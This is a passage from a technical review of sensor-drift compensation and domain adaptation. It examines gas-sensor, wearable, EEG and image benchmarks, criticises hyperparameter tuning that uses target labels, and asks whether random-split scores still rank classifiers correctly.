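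Training on pooled data was ten points more accurate than the method designed for drift, and modelling the drift explicitly added about one more point. But the ensemble that Warner and colleagues rebuilt may be less accurate than the original. On batch 3 it scored 69.8% and the 2012 version 87.8%, although both had trained on batches 1 and 2. Warner and colleagues also seem to have scaled the features over all ten batches at once, which is impossible for a device in use. All their classifiers also depend on fresh labels. By batch 10 the network had trained on about 9,000 labelled measurements, the newest six months old. Even with this regular recalibration, its error was 26%.

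Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, examined how accuracy changes when no new labels are available. They trained on batches 1 to 5, also without toluene, and tested on batches 6 to 10. Fixed voting weights were close to the best possible at first but fell behind as the gap grew, because fixing them assumes that the next batch resembles the last labelled one. Liu and Tang instead fitted a curve to each classifier's best weight over time and extrapolated it. Accuracy still declined, but more slowly.

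### Cross-validation and later batches compared

The 2025 study *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* scored the same kinds of classifier on this dataset both by ten-fold cross-validation over all the data and by training on batches 1 to 5 and testing on batches 6 to 10. AutoML, or automated machine learning, is software that searches for the best combination of classifiers, settings and preprocessing steps.

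| Classifier | F1, ten-fold cross-validation | F1, later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Vergara's ensemble | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The ensemble designed to withstand drift has the lowest score on later batches, below the single support vector machine. Toluene may be part of the reason. Batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene, so the members trained on them can't predict it, and they outvote the others whenever it appears.

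The AutoML result is the most encouraging on this dataset. The search scored 16 points higher on the later batches than the best of the other classifiers, a convolutional network, which scored 0.60. It used no data from those batches, so strictly speaking it isn't adaptation. Switching off the search over preprocessing steps lowered the score to 0.61, about the level of the convolutional network. Starting the search from scratch, instead of from settings that had worked on other datasets, gave 0.63, and keeping only the best single classifier gave 0.68. The published F1 scores by gas cover only five of the six gases and range from 0.46 to 0.88, so it is unclear how the software did on the sixth.

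The same study also reports an F1 of 0.96 after training on the first half of the data, but the test set was probably a random sample from the training period. It has 727 measurements, a fifth of the 3,633 in batches 1 to 5, and its class sizes match the mix of gases in those batches, with only 19 measurements in the rarest class. The 0.96 therefore probably belongs with the cross-validation scores and doesn't show that the drift problem was nearly solved.

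One dataset can't show whether the 16 points would carry over to other sensors. The researchers avoided others because they considered most drift datasets largely synthetic. Wörner and colleagues have since published a year of recordings from a commercial electronic nose, covering diacetyl, 2-phenylethanol and ethanol at various concentrations. They supply both raw signals and precomputed features, so a method developed on the Californian measurements could run on theirs without changes.

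### Settings chosen with labels that users lack

Most adaptation methods have settings, such as how strongly to align the features. In a fair test, researchers choose these settings using labelled source data, or a few labelled target examples if users of the method could obtain them. Many researchers have instead tried many settings and kept those with the highest accuracy on the target data, which requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without.

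*Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (2016) adapts from batch 1 of the gas dataset to each later batch, treating the later batches as unlabelled. It states that all methods had their settings "tuned for the best accuracy", which presumably means accuracy on the later batches. If so, the tuning used labels that the adaptation was supposed to do without.

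*Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation* (2026) was designed to be more rigorous but has the same flaw. In its main method, a first network learns from the labelled batches and then assigns probabilities to both old and new measurements. A second network learns to reproduce those probabilities, so it also learns from the unlabelled new data. The study compared this method with a form of feature alignment and with a combination of the two. It randomly split each target batch into validation and test halves, and repeated this 30 times.

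It then chose the settings with the highest validation accuracy averaged over all 30 divisions. Each measurement in the batch fell into the validation half about 15 times, so the choice used the labels of the whole target batch, including those of every test half. The plain network it was compared with had no such settings and did not benefit from this.

Some of the advantage of picking the best-scoring setting comes from chance. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each is right 60% of the time. In batch 8, with 294 measurements, the standard error of each measured accuracy is 2.9 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the nine measured accuracies will be about 4 points too high. Nine versions of one network make similar mistakes, so the real bias is smaller. In batch 10, with 3,600 measurements, it would be about one point at most. The larger problem is that settings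 often differ in quality, and a user without labels has no way to tell which is best.

Even with this help, adaptation raised accuracy by at most 18% relative to the plain network, across all batches and both ways of training, and in some batches a method did worse than no adaptation. Distillation did better than alignment in most cases. The significance tests overstate how certain this is, because any two random halves of a batch share about half of their measurements, so the 30 repetitions are far from independent.

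Researchers can make a similar choice when they report their results. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones on the same dataset, but gives only the result for each method's best-performing gas. Reported this way, the AutoML software would have had an F1 of 0.88 instead of 0.76.

### Eleven methods on wearables, sleep and bearings

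*ADATIME* (2022) measured how much the choice of settings matters. It compared 11 adaptation methods on five sets of sensor recordings, using the same network and data preparation for all of them. At least five of the 11 were originally published with settings chosen using target labels, and the original papers for three more did not explain how the settings were chosen. For each method and dataset, *ADATIME* tested 100 random combinations of settings, three times each, and applied several rules for choosing the best one.

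The table shows macro-F1 in per cent. "Unchanged" is the score of a network trained on one person or operating condition and tested on another. The middle columns average the published scores of the 11 methods. The ceiling is the score of a network trained on the target's own labels.

| Data | Unchanged | Adapted, settings chosen on source data | Adapted, settings chosen with target labels | Ceiling |
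|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six activities, 30 people (UCIHAR) | 66 | 85 | 88 | 100 |
| Six activities, 36 people (WISDM) | 49 | 53 | 58 | 98 |
| Six activities, 9 people (HHAR) | 63 | 72 | 75 | 99 |
| Sleep stages from one EEG channel | 52 | 60 | 61 | 72 |
| Bearing faults, four operating conditions | 73 | 78 | 83 | 99 |

With settings chosen on source data, adaptation recovered 56%, 9%, 26%, 39% and 19% of the lost accuracy on the five datasets, from top to bottom. With settings chosen by target labels, it recovered 64%, 18%, 34%, 43% and 40%. Adaptation therefore helped on average on all five datasets, but the flawed method of choosing settings by target labels roughly doubled its apparent benefit on two of them.

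For a single method the difference can be much greater. One that aligns the features class by class scored 52.6 on the bearings with settings chosen on source data, 20 points below the unadapted network. With settings chosen using target labels it scored 81.7, nine points above the unadapted network. Readers of a paper that reported only the second score would expect the method to improve accuracy, but it might reduce it.

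The recovered shares are probably too low, because the ceiling is too high. *ADATIME* split each person's windows at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the ceiling network was tested on windows from recordings it had trained on. If the true ceiling for the first dataset were 90 instead of 100, the recovered share would be 79% instead of 56%. In the bearing data, which come from Paderborn, the shift is a change of speed and load. *ADATIME* did not test the harder shift to bearings absent from the training data, which lowered the accuracy of Vieira and colleagues' classifiers far more.

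Adaptation recovered the least accuracy on WISDM, where the mix of activities varies from person to person. That fits the theory, since aligning the features does harm when the class proportions differ. Methods designed for images did as well as those designed for time series, and often better.

*ADATIME* also tried choosing the settings with five labelled target examples per class. Averaged over methods, this was at most about two points better than choosing them with source data, and slightly worse on two datasets. The comparison did not include training on those examples, which is how recalibration works.

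The 2019 study of uncalibrated sensors tested a simpler form of adaptation on the gas dataset. A network trained on batches 1 and 2 went on to learn from its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, on the later batches. Its accuracy averaged about 68% over batches 3 to 10, compared with about 66% for a plain network, and the study reports no significant improvement. On batch 4, the adapted network was ten percentage points less accurate than the plain one. Pseudo-labels help only if enough of them are right, and by batch 8 about two thirds of the plain network's answers were wrong.

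### Plain training in broader comparisons

Outside sensor research, large comparisons between 2020 and 2022 had already lowered expectations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each containing several kinds of picture. A classifier trains on some kinds and is tested on another. Under equal conditions, none of the specialised training methods clearly beat ordinary training on the pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

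DomainBed's methods received no target data. The WILDS benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) used ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including animals photographed by new wildlife cameras and tissue slides from new hospitals. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the shifted data than on familiar data, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. Later that year, an extension by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, but the methods that used these data had only limited success.

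Wild-Time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 approaches on data that changes over time, using five datasets that include news articles and patient records. Performance fell by 20% on average between the training period and later years. These comparisons do not establish whether adaptation works for sensors, because they mostly contain images and text, which have no equivalent of an ageing sensing film that shifts every reading in a similar way. They do show that the failure to beat simple baselines isn't limited to gas sensors.

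A newer approach is to pretrain a large network on many unlabelled recordings, in the hope that it learns features that stay useful over time. Liu and colleagues tested networks of this kind on encrypted traffic, and the networks' large losses in accuracy on later traffic are discouraging. The team blames pretraining that treats every part of a connection alike, so that the network also learns details specific to one session or period.

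Liu and colleagues then built a version whose practice tasks use only the parts of a connection that keep their meaning over time, such as packet lengths, and not random session numbers. They also trained it to give the same output when the unstable parts are scrambled, and added a gradient reversal layer that penalises features revealing the capture date. They report that this version scored higher than all three earlier networks under both the random and the chronological split.

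The last stage of the classifier can also learn after installation, using the quality of the user's connection as a weak label that nobody has to assign. If the system classifies a video stream as a background update, the phone network gives the stream too little capacity and the connection gets worse. The system calculates user satisfaction from a formula for how people perceive speed, so a trial with real users would be a harder test.

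### Muscle signals and brain implants

The strongest evidence that a classifier can work on new people comes from a system trained on varied data, with no adaptation. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues at Meta, *Nature*, 2025) describes a wristband that picks up the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. Its signals vary with each person's anatomy and with the band's position from day to day, and earlier systems of this kind usually needed calibration for each user.

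The group recorded thousands of people and trained networks to recognise gestures, wrist movements and handwriting. They tested the networks in live use on people who had supplied no training data, so near-copies of the training data could not raise the score. The typical new user wrote 20.9 words a minute by moving the fingers as if holding a pen, and made 0.88 correct gestures a second. Errors on new people kept falling as the group trained on more participants, as Saeb and colleagues had found with smartphone data from 30 people.

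Further training on a person's own handwriting improved the result by another 16%, but this calibration required labelled examples. The study also covers only one type of device and provides little evidence of how the electrodes will behave after years of wear.

Implants that read brain signals are the best case for adaptation without fresh labels. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, worked with one paralysed man who wrote by imagining the movements of a pen. The signals drift from day to day, so a fixed decoder gets worse. Their system used a language model to correct the spelling and wording of its output, then trained on the corrected text as if it were the true label. Accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days, clearly better than with the alternatives they tried.

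This is pseudo-labelling, which gained little on the gas sensors. It worked better here because English provides independent evidence about what the man meant to write, and a decoder with a moderate error rate gets enough of each sentence right for the language model to correct the rest. The gas data has no such evidence, because one measurement doesn't indicate which gas the next will contain. Adaptation seems to work when something other than the classifier supplies information about the labels, though the implant result comes from a single person.

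### What a decisive test would need

No comparison so far uses unlabelled sensor data, settings chosen honestly, a sound ceiling and a realistic passage of time all at once. For gas sensors such a test is affordable:

1. Record several units of one sensor array for 18 months, with the gases in a fresh random order each day and a time stamp on every measurement. Keep the labels of the last 12 months sealed.
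2. Ask each team to submit a finished program, including its rule for choosing settings, before anybody opens the sealed labels.
3. Run each program month by month, giving it only the readings available at that point.
4. Score it against the unchanged classifier, against a classifier that receives five labelled measurements of each gas every month, and against a ceiling trained on plentiful labels from the same month but from other days.

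The most important comparison is with a classifier recalibrated each month on five labelled measurements per gas. With six gases and 350 seconds per measurement, recalibrating takes just under three hours a month. Adaptation without labels is worth using if it recovers more of the lost accuracy than recalibration does in most months and on most units, and rarely scores below the unchanged classifier. Otherwise, gas sensor users should recalibrate and keep adaptation for devices that nobody can reach.

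A simpler version using existing data could start now. A team could develop its method on the Californian data, freeze everything, and run it once on Wörner and colleagues' recordings. The *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors* would add a second trial. Its sensors spent more than a year in an ordinary office between two calibrations, each with 200 gas mixtures in random order, so the time of recording does not reveal the mixture. These data are better suited to estimating concentrations than to predicting labels, and some substances are missing from the second calibration. The labels are public, so readers would have to trust that the team ran the method only once.

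## Whether random-split scores still rank classifiers correctly

Builders often choose a classifier by comparing published scores. Many of those scores overstate accuracy in use, but the comparison still leads to the right choice if the classifier that scores best also performs best after a shift.

### A straight line through thousands of classifiers

The evidence that random-split scores still rank classifiers correctly comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new set of test photographs for ImageNet, collected by closely following the original procedure. On one version of the new test set, the 13 classifiers with the best original scores lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

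Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and scored them on both source data and shifted data. They plotted one score against the other on the probit scale, which spreads out accuracies that bunch together near 100%. The probit of an accuracy is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal distribution has that share of its values. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%.

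For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Source data | Shifted data | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
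| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The classifiers lost accuracy on the shifted data, but those that scored higher on the source data usually scored higher on the shifted data too. Changing the settings, training for longer or adding source data changed both scores, but the relationship between them stayed the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two recent alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which accuracy dropped sharply but the rankings stayed stable.

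### Two classifiers on an ageing sensor array

A hypothetical array of four gas sensors shows how such a line can arise. Each sensor reads −1 on average for gas A and 1 for gas B, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One classifier averages all four sensors, another averages only the first two, and both use a threshold of zero. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.5 for the first classifier and 0.71 for the second. The mean readings for the gases therefore lie 2 and 1.41 standard deviations from the threshold, which gives accuracies of 97.7% and 92.1%.

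The sensors then age until each responds half as strongly, while the noise stays the same. The distances halve to 1 and 0.71 standard deviations, and the accuracies fall to 84.1% and 76.0%. The four-sensor classifier is still more accurate. On the probit scale both scores have halved, so if the scores after aging are plotted against the scores before, both classifiers lie on a line with a slope of 0.5.

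If instead only the baselines of sensors 3 and 4 rise, by 3 each, the average of all four sensors rises by 1.5. Gas A then centres on 0.5, so the four-sensor classifier labels most gas A readings as B. Its accuracy falls to 57.9%, while the two-sensor classifier stays at 92.1%.

Miller and colleagues proved a general version of the first case for linear classifiers. In their theorem, the shift changes the distance between two classes and the amount of noise, and moves the classes in a random direction that does not depend on any classifier. With many features, a random direction rarely lines up with the features one classifier relies on, so the probit scores lie near a line. Their simulation had 100,000 features, but the 36-month gas dataset has 128. With 128 features, if the random movement is as large as the noise in one feature and the noise itself is unchanged, a classifier predicted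 from the line to score 84.1% has a 95% probability of scoring between 77.6% and 89.3%. That range is wide enough to reorder classifiers with similar scores, and real drift could reorder them further because it affects particular sensors rather than random directions.

### Where the better score goes with the worse classifier

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides in which classifiers must detect tumours in slides from a new hospital. Classifiers that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. One suspected cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other. To test this, the researchers simulated datasets made of many altered copies of a few small photographs. The shifted scores varied much more when the copies filled the test set than when they filled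 the training set. Overlapping sensor windows are near-copies of this kind, so the straight-line relationship between familiar and shifted scores seen with ordinary photographs may not hold for them.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. A second procedure, which makes 24 copies of the last layer rely on different features, gave 24,000 more. For nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell during some stretches of training as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks,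 as earlier studies had done.

Four of five other datasets, including a set of research papers from Wild-Time, showed the same inverse relation to some extent. However, the Camelyon17 classifiers were variants of one network, and their source scores differed little under ordinary training. The Camelyon17 result is therefore more relevant to deciding when to stop training than to choosing a kind of classifier. Teney and colleagues also say it is hard to estimate how common the inverse relation is.

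Their explanation is that some features help only in the source data. For a simple linear model, they proved that adding such a feature lowers error on the source data and, if the feature's relationship to the label changes enough, raises error on shifted data. In a wristband recording, the strap's angle during one person's walk could be such a feature.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images where the region of the world was a clue to the label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher source accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks had not fitted all the noisy labels.

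A network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details, and it makes mistakes when those details change. In a simulation with a linear classifier, adding noisy data raised accuracy on the source data but lowered it on the shifted data, because the classifier memorised more wrong labels. The satellite experiment had far more noise than a careful experimenter would accept. Still, most activity recordings probably contain some wrong labels, because a volunteer can easily mark the change from walking to standing a second too late.

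### Rankings on data split by date

The image studies mostly compared neural networks. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) compared very different methods on eight datasets of business and weather records. Five of the tasks were to predict a quantity, such as a delivery time, and three to predict one of two labels. For each dataset they made three splits by date and three random splits of the same sizes, and trained four methods 15 times on each.

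XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, had a smaller lead on the later data than with random splits in six of the eight datasets. TabR, a network that looks up similar training examples, beat a plain network on the cooking-time and insurance data with random splits, but came slightly behind it on both in the benchmark's main test, which splits by date. Methods that look up similar examples benefit most from near-copies, as nearest neighbours did in Dehghani and colleagues' tests on fitness exercises.

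The ranking changed less at the top than in the middle. In the main test, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9 among 18 methods, second to an ensemble of neural networks at 2.4. Someone who had chosen XGBoost from its random-split scores would have overestimated its lead but still had a good method.

*Time to Split* (2025) reports a similar instability in systems that recommend the next item to a user. The models' ranking regularly differed between the usual leave-one-out test and a split at one date for all users.

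### What the sensor comparisons show

The best evidence from sensor data that random-split scores still rank classifiers correctly comes from *fNIRSAtlas*, which compared ten classifiers on 23 tasks. Testing on blocks of consecutive trials from a session, instead of shuffled trials, changed the ranking only by swapping sixth and seventh place. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.94, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

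The order also changed little on new people. When the training and test data came from the same people, linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, led with 64.9%, against 62.2% for a small convolutional network. On new people the network led with 57.8% against 56.8%, though the difference was not significant. The only other change in the ranking by average accuracy was that seventh and eighth place swapped. But shuffling had raised the average accuracy by only 1.3 points in these data, so they are a weak test of whether inflated scores change the ranking.

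Where recognising the recording raises scores more, the ranking has changed. In the silver mine, Platte and colleagues found that eight ways of describing the magnetic field ranked differently on the random split than in tests on a new phone or person. In the EEG dispute, EEG-ChannelNet clearly beat Li's convolutional network on photographs shown in blocks, when both were trained on pooled data. On the 40,000 photographs shown in random order, EEG-ChannelNet scored at chance and Li's network slightly above. The second set of recordings came from a different person and experiment, so some of the reversal may not be due to the blocks.

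Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, shows how a classifier can outscore others by recognising sessions alone. An earlier study had classified crop diseases with a macro-F1 of 0.878 from photographs and 0.904 from photographs plus greenhouse sensor readings. Kang gave a random forest only the date and time of each photograph, and it scored 0.910 on the same split. In that split, 91.9% of the test images had the same sensor readings as a training image, and 31.5% were themselves in the training set.

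Kang then made new splits of the whole dataset and left out the photographs. With a random split, the date and time gave a macro-F1 of 0.899 and the greenhouse readings gave 0.885. When all images with the same readings stayed on one side of the split, the greenhouse readings scored higher, at 0.653 against 0.595 for the date and time. Either difference could be due to chance.

Most studies do not report enough to show whether random-split scores rank classifiers correctly. For instance, *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) compares many activity classifiers on held-out people but uses a random split for only one of them. That classifier's macro-F1 on one dataset was 0.967 with the random split and 0.935 on held-out people. Scores for one classifier can show inflation but not whether the ranking changed.

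### When the order should hold

Random-split scores should still rank classifiers correctly when all the classifiers rely on the same features and the shift makes the task harder for all of them in the same way, as in the ageing array. The ranking should be wrong when the top classifier scores highest because it recognises sessions.

Suppose a classifier recognises which session a test window came from for a fraction r of the windows and labels all of those correctly. It also labels a fraction g of the remaining windows correctly. Its random-split error is then (1 − r) × (1 − g). In new sessions r is zero, so the error is 1 − g. The table compares three hypothetical networks.

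| Network | r | g | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network 1 | 90% | 85% | 98.5% | 85% |
| Large network 2 | 90% | 70% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Small network | 50% | 85% | 92.5% | 85% |

The random split ranks the two large networks correctly because they recognise sessions equally well, but it shrinks the gap between them from 15 points to 1.5, which chance could easily hide. It also puts the second large network 4.5 points above the small one, although the small network scores 15 points higher in new sessions.

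A builder can check for this by applying Chaibub Neto and colleagues' shuffling test to whole sessions instead of people and measuring how far each candidate classifier scores above chance. If the margins are similar, the random-split ranking is more trustworthy.

### Choosing a classifier and reading a leaderboard

Miller and colleagues concluded that a builder can choose the classifier with the best source score if accuracy under the relevant shifts rises linearly with source accuracy. With sensor data, the builder rarely knows beforehand whether this is true. It is safer to choose by accuracy on held-out sessions, people or later dates, whichever matches the intended use, and then measure the chosen classifier's accuracy on other held-out groups.

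Published random-split scores are still of some use for comparing classifiers. If one variant of a method scores much higher than another, the difference is probably real. A lead of a point or two near 100% means little, and so does the lead of a nearest-neighbour method or a large network over a simple classifier that cannot memorise single windows. Many benchmarks recommend discarding every classifier without a top score on the source data, but researchers who do this will miss any discarded classifier that does better after a shift.

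Correcting old leaderboards is often impossible because their datasets lack the time stamps needed for a split by date. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for tabular data. Of those without other faults, 53 could contain drift, but only 15 had time stamps.

### A comparison that would test it for sensors

A direct test needs no new recordings:

1. Choose ten or more datasets with several people, devices or components, where each class occurs in many sessions and the time of recording does not give away the label.
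2. Set aside a third of the groups in each dataset for the final score.
3. Train at least 20 classifiers of different kinds on the rest, including nearest neighbours, decision trees, linear methods and large networks. Choose each one's settings once with a random split and once with a grouped split, using equal amounts of training data.
4. Rank the classifiers by each split and compare both rankings with the ranking on the final groups.
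5. Measure how much accuracy a builder loses on the final groups by picking the random-split winner instead of the grouped-split winner.

Repeating the test with different groups set aside would show how much the rankings vary by chance. If the random split predicted the final ranking about as well as the grouped split did, researchers could still use old sensor leaderboards to rank classifiers, but not to estimate their accuracy. If the random split did worse mainly for the classifiers that do best in the shuffling test, the likely cause would be that those classifiers recognize sessions.
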